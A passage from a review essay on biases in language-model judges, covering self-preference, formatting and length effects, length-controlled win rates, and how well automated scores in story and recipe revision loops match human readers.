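The paraphrase test in the translation experiment did not establish whether models overrate their own work because they favour its style or because they miss its mistakes. A judge may also choose its own text because that text is better. A strong model should usually choose its own answers over a weak model's, so a high rate of choosing itself is not evidence of bias.

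Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put the problem in a formula. Let δ be how much better the judge's answer is than the rival answer, and b the judge's bias towards its own work. The probability that the judge chooses its own answer is

P(own) = σ(δ + b),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. The judge's choices reveal only the sum δ + b. To find b, researchers need a separate estimate of δ, and open-ended writing has no answer key to supply one.

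In self-refinement, the same model usually writes both the draft and the revision, so b cancels out if it is the same for both. If the revision fits the model's preferred style better than the draft did, b inflates the gain. This is most likely when a person wrote the draft, as in the essay experiment.

### Recognition and familiarity

Researchers still debate the explanations proposed in two 2024 papers. In one, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) increased both the recognition and the preference.

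Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges like text they find predictable. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the judge gives to token i after reading the ones before it. Low perplexity means the text is close to what the judge would have written. If judges favour low-perplexity text, they don't need to recognise their own writing to prefer it, and they should also favour predictable text by other authors. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for judging, but warns that the bias may persist because different models are trained on much of the same text.

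Text quality complicates both explanations, because a stronger model may recognise its own text more reliably and also write better text. The two abilities could therefore rise together without one causing the other.

### Comparing a judge with other judges

One way to estimate δ is to use tasks with checkable answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models chose their own answers more often, but that much of this preference was justified because the answers were better. Judges still favoured some of their own wrong answers, especially on questions they had trouble answering. They did this less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

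For open-ended requests, Chen and colleagues used a panel of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the standard. They defined a judge's bias as how often it chose its own answers minus how often the panel chose them. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, but the panel chose Qwen's 54.5% of the time, so Qwen underrated itself by about 2 points. Llama chose Qwen's answers 50% of the time, so it overrated itself by 4.5 points.

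Small models seemed far more biased. With Llama-3.1-70B again as the rival, the bias was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. However, a judge that can't distinguish good answers from bad would produce the same pattern. If it picks at random, it chooses its own answer half the time, so its measured bias is 50% minus the share of comparisons its answers won with the panel. A tiny model whose answers won 8% of those comparisons would show a bias of 42 points without favouring itself.

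*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) finds that question difficulty confounds much of the earlier evidence that models prefer their own answers. The questions a model answers wrongly tend to be hard, and it may also be unsure which answer to a hard question is better, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. The researchers reproduced four well-known papers and compared the results with a matched control group. Uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. After controlling for it, 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative bias, and half of the reported values were no longer statistically significant.

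Chen and colleagues also tested whether style matters by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. With an "attractive" style, the bias of the base Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. With a humorous style, the bias of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4 to 5.9. This suggests judges respond to their own phrasing. But a strong model that rewrites both answers may also make them more equal in quality, which would shrink the apparent bias of a judge that was partly guessing. The researchers checked that the rewriting preserved the answers' meaning, but did not check whether it preserved the difference in quality.

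### When the reference judges are wrong

These findings depend on the panel being right. Chen and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model. People chose the large model's answer 63% of the time, and the panel chose it 66% of the time. But the panel and the people agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. Chance would give about 54% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.43. The panel could estimate an overall win rate well, but it was much less reliable about which particular verdicts were mistakes.

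In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own one-sentence news summaries with summaries by GPT-3.5, and used a panel of three other models for the reference verdicts. They marked a verdict as biased if Llama chose its own summary and the panel chose the other one. They then had people check 283 of the panel's decisions. People agreed with the panel 80.2% of the time overall, but only 43.8% of the time on the cases marked as biased. If people always had to pick one of the two summaries, they sided with Llama in more than half of those cases.

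The published percentages imply only about 30 to 60 such cases, so the true figure could easily be 50%. Even 50% would be a problem, and it is what one should expect when the panel is no more accurate than the judge, because looking only at disagreements selects the cases where the panel is least reliable. If both are right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on 32% of pairs, and the panel will be wrong in half of those.

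This also casts doubt on the remedy in the same paper. Barzdukas and colleagues changed Llama's internal activations to make it less likely to favour its own summaries, which reversed up to 97% of the verdicts marked as biased. The human evidence suggests that many of those reversals may have moved the verdict away from the summary that readers preferred. One version of the method also reversed about 90% of the verdicts in which Llama and the panel had both chosen Llama's summary, so it seems to have made Llama less likely to choose its own summary whether or not the choice was justified.

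### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to make δ roughly zero. Twenty models answered 100 requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote no answers, scored each answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times.

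Each judge's bias was the rate at which it chose its own answers minus a baseline rate. The baseline was how often the judge consistently chose a designated answer when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, choosing its own answers in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others most, with 19.3% against 42.2%. Of the twenty models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed almost no bias. Seven of the twenty were poor judges even when one answer was clearly better, so their results mean little. Of the other thirteen, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three were within 8 points of their baseline.

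Subtracting Yang and colleagues' baseline corrects only for inconsistent verdicts. It doesn't remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although they intended it to. Their definition counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline is half the share of consistent verdicts, whichever answers the judge prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will therefore still seem to favour itself.

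The answers may not have been equally good either. GPT-5 and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the difference the researchers treated as negligible. Three experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs, which is reasonable for pairs chosen to be hard. But if the two scorers consistently undervalue one model's answers, that model will look biased even when it rates its own answers correctly.

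Four models that favoured their own text showed 31.5% less bias on average when they judged relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately and the majority of those choices decided the winner. Asking them to explain their reasoning before choosing sometimes increased the bias slightly, although long reasoning had helped on tasks with checkable answers.

### Story ingredients and authorship labels

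Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They gave ten models a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model picked 20 as the most useful for a single story, and repeated this 30 times. Because the models wrote no prose, a judge could not respond to its own phrasing. The models still had recognisable preferences. In 50.7% of cases, a simple classifier correctly identified which of the ten had made a selection.

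All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own selections a higher average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that can be written, in simplified form, as

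score = β × (1 if the selection is the judge's own, otherwise 0) + judge's leniency + quality of the selecting model + noise.

The estimate of β was 0.18 points with all ten judges. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. Without them, the estimate was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

Individual judges can be biased even when the average bias is zero. When the researchers let β vary between judges, its average was still not significant, but its standard deviation across judges was between 0.4 and 0.6 points. As with the equal-quality pairs, some judges seem to favour their own work and others to mark it down.

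In a second experiment, the same judges scored selections labelled either as their own or as another language model's. Half of the labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, and its actual source had no significant effect. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. For six of them, the label "own" raised scores above the unlabelled level and the label "other" lowered scores below it.

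The researchers repeated the labelling test on research proposals that a separate model had rewritten to reduce differences in style. Self-labels raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 and the novelty score by slightly more, but lowered the feasibility score.

Chae and colleagues take the blind result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. This is weak evidence for prose, because perplexity depends on wording and all the models chose from the same ready-made sentences. The experiment shows that judges have no general preference for their own creative choices when they don't know who made them, but they might still favour their own sentences. No people scored the selections, so it is unknown which judges agreed most closely with readers.

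*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for written medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer, even after corrections for order and leniency. Revealing who had written the answers reduced the bias by about 8%. The preference may have survived blind judging because the answers were prose, but it is less clear why the labels had a different effect. As with Chen and colleagues' panel, the result depends on the outside judges being right.

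A label effect may matter little in self-refinement if the judge is told that it wrote both the draft and the revision. The effect would be a problem when a model compares its own rewrite with a person's draft or another system's rewrite.

### Corrections to a model's own draft

A model that favours its own writing might also resist changing it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with requirements that a program could check, such as writing in capital letters or including a given word. They collected 85 drafts that broke one of these requirements and paired each with an edit that the program confirmed would fix the fault without breaking another requirement. The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A different model judged the same draft and edit without the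 conversation history.

Models rejected 15.3% of the edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there was no sign that models defended their own drafts. Guey and Bougault caution that they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. The comparison models also varied in strictness. Their average rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they were judging, while the rates for models judging edits to their own drafts were all between 13.7% and 17.5%. A strict comparison model could have hidden some reluctance by a model to accept edits to its own drafts.

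A model classified the authors' reasons for rejecting edits. It attributed only one rejection in 39 to a simple preference for the original, and the rest to a flaw in the edit. One edit, for example, added a required name to a limerick but broke its rhyme scheme. The program had confirmed only that the name was there, not that the poem was better, so the author may have been right to reject the edit.

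The four models were fairly small, chosen because stronger models make too few of these mistakes. Checking whether a name is missing also depends much less on taste than judging whether a paragraph reads well. The result is good evidence that models aren't generally reluctant to accept correction, but it doesn't show how a model judges its own style.

### Headings, bullet points and bold type

A judge can also reward features, such as formatting, that its own text shares with many other texts. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. Two people also read 30 of the pairs, in random order, and chose the version they would rather read and use.

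The table shows how often each judge chose markdown on those 30 pairs. The creative-writing column is based on only 20 comparisons per judge (ten pairs, each shown in both orders), and the length column on 50. Both columns give the share of choices for one version minus the share for the other, so zero means no preference.

| Judge | Chose markdown (30 pairs) | Markdown minus prose, creative writing | Longer minus shorter, padded answers |
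|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | −0.45 | −0.04 |
| Two people | 57% | not tested | not tested |

Four of the five judges chose markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did, while GPT-4o was close to the human rate. The judges' percentages count a tie as not choosing markdown, which affects Llama most. Llama chose prose only 3% of the time, and its other non-markdown verdicts were ties. With ties dropped, it chose markdown about 96% of the time, nearly as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time, the same as the human figure.

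The human figure of 57% is imprecise. It comes from two readers, Soumik and a volunteer, who agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would give, and its margin of error is about 13 points. Even so, a true human preference of 70% would be well below the figures for both Gemini models and Claude. A judge's 97% doesn't have to mean a strong preference, because a slight preference for markdown, applied consistently, would produce the same figure. A win rate counts choices without measuring how strong the preference is, so it would make a small difference in presentation look like a large gain in quality.

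Formatting influences judges less when they compare stories. Three of the judges preferred markdown in nearly every comparison on mathematics, but their preference was much weaker or absent for creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose. The bias is more likely to inflate gains when a model revises a chat reply or a report by adding headings and lists.

### Length, with and without a check at each step

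Judges also differ in whether they prefer longer answers. Soumik had a model pad 50 short answers without adding facts. Both Gemini models and Llama tended to prefer the longer version, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. When Soumik instead cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, so even the three that tended to prefer padding could detect missing content.

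People and judges may mean different things by "verbose". In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges were largely measuring length, while people seem to have also considered other things, perhaps including whether the length was justified.

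A revision loop can make this worse by adding something in every round. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary self-refinement with a version in which the model also judges each rewrite. If the model prefers the rewrite, the rewrite replaces the current answer and the loop continues. Otherwise the loop keeps the current answer and stops. It runs for at most ten rounds.

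Without this check, later answers were often worse than earlier ones. The ninth rewrite beat the sixth only 40% of the time, and the fifth beat the second only 33%. In a published example, a one-sentence description of summer became wordier as the rounds went on. With the check, the fifth rewrite beat the second 81% of the time. The first rewrite beat the original answer in 94% of comparisons, and the fourth and fifth beat it in all of them.

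These last figures overstate the method's gains. The model writes a fifth version only if it has rated each of the first four rewrites an improvement, and on the main dataset most answers were rewritten only once or twice. The win rates for later rounds therefore come from the minority of tasks where the model kept rating its rewrites as better. The paper uses GPT-4 as its scorer unless it specifies another, so the judge was probably GPT-4 rather than the model that wrote the answers, but no people compared them.

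The stopping rule is also less precise than it looks. When the model compared the final answer with the rejected rewrite again, it made the same choice only about half the time. Its choices at that point were effectively random, and accepting rewrites on that basis can select for scoring errors, as in the translation experiment.

The evidence that unchecked revisions grow longer comes mostly from the one example about summer. But when Cayir and colleagues started the checked loop with deliberately wordy answers and listed conciseness among the criteria, the answers became 52% shorter on average. The loop's effect on length depends on the starting text and the instructions as well as on the check.

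### What a length correction repairs

Researchers can also leave the texts alone and adjust the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a widely used test of chatbots. A simple version of the idea fits a curve to many of the judge's choices:

P(revision chosen) = σ(a + c × d)

Here d is how much longer the revision is than the draft, c is how strongly length affects the judge's choice, and a is the judge's preference when the lengths are equal. The corrected win rate is σ(a). In an invented example, a is 0.4 and the extra length adds 0.6. The raw win rate is σ(1.0), or 73%, and the corrected one is σ(0.4), or 60%.

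This removes the advantage that a revision gets just for being longer, if the length differences vary enough to estimate c. If every revision is about twice as long as its draft, the data can't separate the effect of length from the effect of revision, and the corrected figure is a guess about revisions of the same length as their drafts, which the data don't include.

The length correction can also hide real improvement. A rewrite that supplies a missing step or answers a neglected part of the question is usually longer, and the correction discounts those useful words as if they were padding. It adjusts only for length, so a judge that favours bullet points or a confident tone will still reward them when the texts are equally long.

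Cayir and colleagues fine-tuned models on either original or revised answers and report raw and length-controlled win rates for both. For Llama 3.1-8B, training on revised answers raised the raw win rate from 79.3% to 84.8% and the length-controlled rate from 34.8% to 37.5%. Some of the advantage therefore remains after correcting for length. The difference between the two gains doesn't show how much was due to length, because the two tests use different opponents.

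A length-controlled win rate still reflects the judge's preferences, not readers'. It sets the influence of length to zero, but readers may have their own preferences about length, which may differ between a story and a set of instructions. To remove only the part of the judge's length preference that readers don't share, researchers would need people to compare some of the same pairs, with enough variation in length to estimate c for readers too.

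## Stories and recipes: revision loops and the people who read the results

Fiction readers differ about much more than length. One wants a twist, another a believable character, and neither is wrong. Several recent projects revise stories in a loop, but few had readers compare the results with anything else.

### Stories revised for one reader

*PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) made these differences in taste part of the loop. A person first scores four film synopses and comments on them. A Llama model uses these to describe the person's taste and draw up three to five criteria the person would probably apply. It then writes a synopsis for a new film and, for up to seven rounds, criticises it from that person's point of view and rewrites it.

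Fourteen graduate students read three synopses, in random order, for each of four film premises. One synopsis came from PREFINE and one from ordinary Self-Refine, which used a fixed list of story qualities. The third was a single attempt by a model that had seen the student's earlier ratings. The students scored each synopsis out of 10 for how much they liked it and ranked the three. GPT-4o scored synopses for 900 other cases based on film reviews.

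| Method | Uses the reader's earlier ratings | Revises | Students' score | Students' average rank | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREFINE | yes | yes | 7.82 | 1.35 | 7.49 |
| Self-Refine | no | yes | 6.70 | 1.98 | 7.34 |
| Single attempt with ratings | yes | no | 5.39 | 2.67 | 7.23 |
| Plain first draft | no | no | not tested | not tested | 7.25 |

Self-Refine beat the single attempt by 1.3 points, even though the single attempt used information about the reader and Self-Refine did not. PREFINE had the same information as the single attempt and beat it by 2.4 points. This is fairly good evidence that revision helps, but length may explain part of the gains. In the larger set, the single attempts averaged 381 tokens, compared with 481 for PREFINE and 487 for Self-Refine.

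Length can't explain why the students preferred PREFINE to Self-Refine. PREFINE's lead averaged 1.1 points, but it was 2.4 points on one premise and 0.6 to 0.8 on the other three. Because both methods revise, the lead reflects the value of knowing the reader's taste more than the value of revising.

The students never saw an unrevised first draft, so their scores don't show how much revision with Self-Refine improved the drafts. A better first prompt might also have made revision unnecessary. Ueda and Takayanagi had the model describe the reader's taste, then write a single version with that description in the prompt. No students rated these versions, but GPT-4o gave them 7.45 on average, almost the same as PREFINE's 7.49. Applying PREFINE to them left the average at 7.45.

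GPT-4o probably missed real differences, though. It put PREFINE only 0.15 points above Self-Refine, while the students put it 1.1 points above. The paper gives no win rates for the students, but their rankings allow an estimate. A method's average rank is 1 plus its chances of losing to each of its two rivals, so PREFINE's rank of 1.35 means it won 82.5% of its comparisons overall and at least 65% of those with Self-Refine. By GPT-4o's scores, with ties dropped, PREFINE won 64% of its comparisons with Self-Refine and 67% of those with the single attempt. The students and GPT-4o read different synopses, but the students clearly preferred PREFINE more strongly.

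### A win rate that seems too high

Ueda and Takayanagi also tested longer plots, this time without human readers. The judge was a small Llama model they had trained to predict individual readers' choices. It chose PREFINE over Self-Refine 83% of the time, and Self-Refine over the plain first draft 96% of the time. These figures exclude the verdicts that changed when the two plots swapped places, about half of the total.

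In an earlier check, this judge had matched readers' choices only 63.3% of the time. Suppose that readers prefer the revision with probability p, and that the judge agrees with them with probability a, whichever version they prefer. The judge's win rate for the revision is then

pa + (1 − p)(1 − a).

With a judge accuracy of a = 0.633, the expected win rate can't exceed 63.3%, even if every reader prefers the revision. Dropping the verdicts that changed when the order was swapped would raise a to about 75% if the judge's errors in the two orders were independent. The 96% win rate is far above both figures. Either the judge was much more accurate on these plots than in its earlier check, or its mistakes mostly favoured the revision.

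The formula also shows that a judge's mistakes pull the win rate towards 50% if they don't favour either version, so inaccuracy alone doesn't inflate a gain. This may be why PREFINE's advantage was smaller when GPT-4o was the judge than when the students were.

### Children's stories from Persian proverbs

Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation*. They asked models to write children's stories that convey the meaning of a proverb. In the revision loop, a model wrote a story, scored and criticised it in the role of critic, and revised it in the role of editor.

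People then compared 40 first drafts by Gemma 3 27B with the model's revisions of the same stories, without knowing which was which. They preferred the revision in 65% of cases, which is encouraging but not conclusive. Assuming no ties, that is 26 against 14, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time if readers had no preference.

The change in the judge's score did not significantly predict which version people preferred. In an earlier check, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave scores for overall quality that agreed fairly closely with the average of three graduate students' scores (a coefficient of 0.72). But half of the 80 stories in that check were by people and half by GPT-4.1, so they probably differed more than a draft and its revision do. The sample also had only 40 pairs, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.3 to be significant.

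### Nine students and one set of stories

In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model comment on each other's science fiction. Each copy had a persona, such as an ecological or a futuristic writer. It wrote a story of about 300 words, read comments from the other two and revised. The researchers hid each copy's revisions from the others to keep the stories from becoming alike. This is close to self-refinement, since the same model writes, comments and revises.

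GPT-4o scored the stories from 0 to 5 on five qualities, including characters and world-building. Stories written by Llama 3.2 3B averaged 4.00 across the five qualities with LLM Review and 3.54 with a single attempt. The best rival method, in which copies of the model discuss their drafts, averaged 3.84.

Nine students then scored stories on the same scale. Their average was 3.98, almost the same as the judge's, and their combined scores for individual stories correlated with the judge's at 0.61 to 0.69. However, they read only stories from LLM Review, with no single attempts or stories from the rival methods for comparison.

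The students' scores for LLM Review's stories nearly matched GPT-4o's, but we don't know how closely the two would agree on the single attempts. If the students would have given the single attempts 3.98 as well, the whole gain of 0.46 would come from GPT-4o scoring single attempts too low.

The correlations don't settle this either. They show that the judge can tell better LLM Review stories from weaker ones, but stories produced by another method may differ in ways that affect the judge and a human reader differently.

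The spread of the scores suggests one such difference. The standard deviation was about 1.1 points for the single attempts and about 0.25 for LLM Review. A few very low marks could explain the wider spread. If one in ten of the single attempts scored zero and the rest scored about 4, the average and the spread would both be close to the reported figures. LLM Review would then mainly be preventing failures, which is useful but doesn't make a typical story better.

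Readers could have checked this with little extra work. If their scores for single attempts varied as much as GPT-4o's, 50 stories from each method would give a standard error of about 0.16, small enough to detect a gain of 0.46. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), on suspenseful and humorous stories, had a suitable design because three people rated each story continuation from every method it compared. The judge's differences between methods could therefore be checked against human scores.

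Li and colleagues also varied the number of rounds. The scores GPT-4o gave for most qualities peaked after three rounds, while those for scientific concepts and logic rose slightly until the fourth and then fell. No people read the stories from different rounds, and their ratings might have peaked earlier or later. The method uses about nine times as much computation as a single attempt, but the researchers didn't compare it with the best of nine single attempts.

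### An editor that scores its own advice

*Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (Valdivia and Burelli, 2026) describes a board game for children aged three to six. The children pick tiles, such as a cat, a kitchen and a black dress, and a model writes a story that uses them. An editor model scores the story and suggests changes, and the first model then revises it.

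The writer was always Gemma 2 2B, a very small model. Five editors scored the same first drafts, and each then guided its own series of rewrites.

| Editor | First draft | First rewrite | Fourth rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (also the writer) | 74% | 82% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 79% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 81% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 81% | 86% |

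These scores are the main evidence that the stories improved, and they all come from judges inside the revision loop. The editors' scores for identical drafts differed by as much as 14 points, about the same as the average gain in their scores over the whole loop.

The largest rise came with the first rewrite, which was also when the editor's prompt changed. For the draft, the editor saw only the story and the scoring criteria. From then on, it also saw the previous version and its own earlier evaluation, and had to judge whether the new story was an improvement. Seeing similar history had probably inflated GPT-3.5's scores in the application-essay experiment. Valdivia and Burelli could have checked for the same effect by having a fresh editor score each version on its own.

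Gemma 2 2B, the model that edited its own stories, gave the highest final score, but this isn't good evidence of self-preference. It gave its own first drafts 74%, in the middle of the range for the five editors. By the fourth rewrite each editor was scoring different stories, so the final scores don't show which editor was more generous.

Some of the improvement is probably real. The editors mostly checked whether the story used the tiles the children had picked, and a model can easily add a black dress when told it is missing. Two professional story writers and a designer of the game looked at some results and thought the stories had become more coherent and closer to the children's choices. Valdivia and Burelli call this a preliminary check and the editors' scores a synthetic measure of quality. No children or teachers rated the stories.

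### Recipes that nobody tasted

Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Recipes for Creativity*, used a loop to invent recipes for the Pillsbury Bake-Off, an American cooking contest. In each iteration, the model sees recipes that have scored well so far and writes a new one. An in-loop judge then decides which recipes to keep as examples. This isn't strictly self-refinement, because the loop doesn't edit a draft.

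That judge scored the recipe for taste, appearance, creativity and crowd appeal. It also scored a short accompanying story, which a model has to make up, for qualities such as family traditions and personal passion. One recipe was for crescent rolls with matcha and parmesan cream on them, and its story was about growing up in a multicultural city.

Four models, including one that had also served as an in-loop judge, then scored the best recipe from each run for creativity, without seeing its story. The in-loop score rose from 4.00 out of 5 with a single iteration to 4.71 with repeated search, but the final creativity score stayed at about 4.1. The two scores measured different things, so this doesn't prove that the in-loop judge was wrong. The recipes may have become better contest entries without becoming more creative.

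In a separate comparison, running more iterations made almost no difference to the final scores, which were 3.92 after 5 iterations, 3.84 after 15 and 3.93 after 30. The choice of in-loop judge mattered more. Recipes chosen by the larger of two Meta models scored 0.16 points lower for creativity than those chosen by the smaller one. The larger model was also one of the four final judges, so any preference for its own choices should have raised their scores.

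Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design of the judge deserves more attention than extra rounds. Their evidence supports this only modestly, because the judge and the temperature setting together explained about 2% of the variation in the final scores. No people judged or cooked the recipes.

The machine recipes scored higher than 30 human entries, which averaged 3.64. But the final judges could not taste either set. When the researchers tested the scoring models on the human entries, the contest's winner came near the top but not first. The winner also scored higher for originality than the machine recipes.

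### Full marks for machine stories

A model judge can have an even more basic problem with fiction if it scores stories so close to the top of the scale that it has no room to mark better ones higher. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), 115 people and a Llama 3.3 70B judge rated the same 200 stories. Half came from Reddit and half from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study hid each story's authorship from both the people and the judge.

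| Quality (1 to 5) | People: human / machine stories | Judge: human / machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 3.17 / 3.54 | 4.86 / 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 / 3.50 | 4.42 / 4.97 |
| Originality | 3.13 / 3.18 | 4.68 / 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 / 3.27 | 4.90 / 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 / 3.07 | 4.77 / 4.90 |

People rated the machine stories significantly higher on two of the eleven qualities, elaboration and authenticity, and the other nine showed no significant difference. The judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all eleven. On six of them, including originality and creativity, it gave every machine story a perfect 5.

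For elaboration, people rated the machine stories 0.37 points higher than the human ones, the largest difference they saw. The judge had already given the human stories 4.86 out of 5, so the ceiling limited the lead it could give the machine stories to 0.14. For originality, where people saw almost no difference, the judge gave them a lead of 0.32. The sizes of the judge's differences are therefore a poor guide to what readers noticed.

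In a revision loop, the same ceiling would hide both gains and losses. Suppose readers rate a model's story 3.3 for creativity and the judge gives it 5. A rewrite that readers rate 3.8 can't score higher with the judge, and one they rate 2.8 may still get a 5, because this judge gave full marks to all 100 machine stories, however much readers liked them. A loop that accepts rewrites with equal scores would then let worse ones through.

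Asking the judge to compare two versions directly avoids the ceiling, but a forced choice can again depend on tone or formatting.

The human ratings have limits too. Each story had only about two, so the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of a quarter of a point. Noise in the ratings also lowers their agreement with the judge, which was weak even on the human stories (a rank correlation of at most 0.31, and 0.01 for surprise). More than 90% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the Reddit stories into Italian. Anyone who read the translations was reading a model's prose in both groups, which may have made the groups harder to distinguish. Tutone and colleagues also tested only one judge, and other judges may use more of the scale.

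### How often judges agree with readers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tests many judges on a larger scale. It contains 2,480 pairs of human-written Reddit stories, each pair written to the same prompt. The story counted as better has clearly more upvotes (readers' votes of approval), despite being posted later and having less time to collect them. Before balancing, the more popular story was longer 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

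Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the readers on 73% of pairs and GPT-4.1 on 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Two small open models agreed on 58% and 60%. The best models that Fein and colleagues trained on other Reddit stories reached 78%. Upvotes also depend on humour and the author's reputation, so a judge of quality alone should not be expected to reach 100%. All the general-purpose judges are now old, and newer ones may do better.

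Training on readers' opinions has helped elsewhere too. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a small model trained on book reviews that matched human ratings of long stories better than GPT-4o did. In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) based the automatic judge for a Google DeepMind writing tool on expert writers' preferences and tried out the tool with 42 experts. Some of the writers objected to the idea that one kind of story structure suits every writing culture. Training a judge on more opinions doesn't resolve that objection, because the judge still has to give each story one score even when readers want different things from it.

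A scorer that matches readers' preferences on human stories also may not match them on a model's drafts and revisions. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used one of their trained scorers to pick the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 people compared the two, they chose the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. A revision loop usually chooses between versions that are much more alike, so readers would probably notice even less benefit.

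The same scorer did even worse on five public tests that mostly compare edited drafts, largely of machine-written text. It chose the preferred version 47% to 54% of the time on four of them, which is about chance, and 67% of the time on the fifth.

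## Revision guided by a scorer trained on professional editors' changes

A scorer trained on readers' votes for finished stories was little help in comparing edited drafts. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained one on professional writers' edits instead. A language model still rewrites its own draft, but this scorer is used to choose the rewrite. Most of the story loops had no such scorer. Unlike the feedback that worked in translation, this method doesn't need a correct reference text.

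### What professional writers change

The training data come from an earlier study by the same researchers, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 1,057 paragraphs of about 200 words each, mostly literary fiction, and 18 writers with formal training in creative writing edited them. Unlike the 2023 dialogue drafts, these came from a sensible prompt, which told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language and to leave things unsaid.

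The writers made 8,035 edits and assigned nearly all of them to seven categories. Awkward wording accounted for 28%, poor sentence structure for 20%, needless exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The other three categories were overwrought prose, missing detail and inconsistent tenses. In one edit, a model had written of "the unsaid words that floated between them", and the writer specified what the character had not said, that her boyfriend was black. About 18% of the edits mainly deleted text and only 8% mainly added it.

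Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two made about six, and the three often marked different passages. So a scorer has no single professional standard to learn, though the paragraphs from all three models needed much the same kinds of repair.

### Learning from before and after

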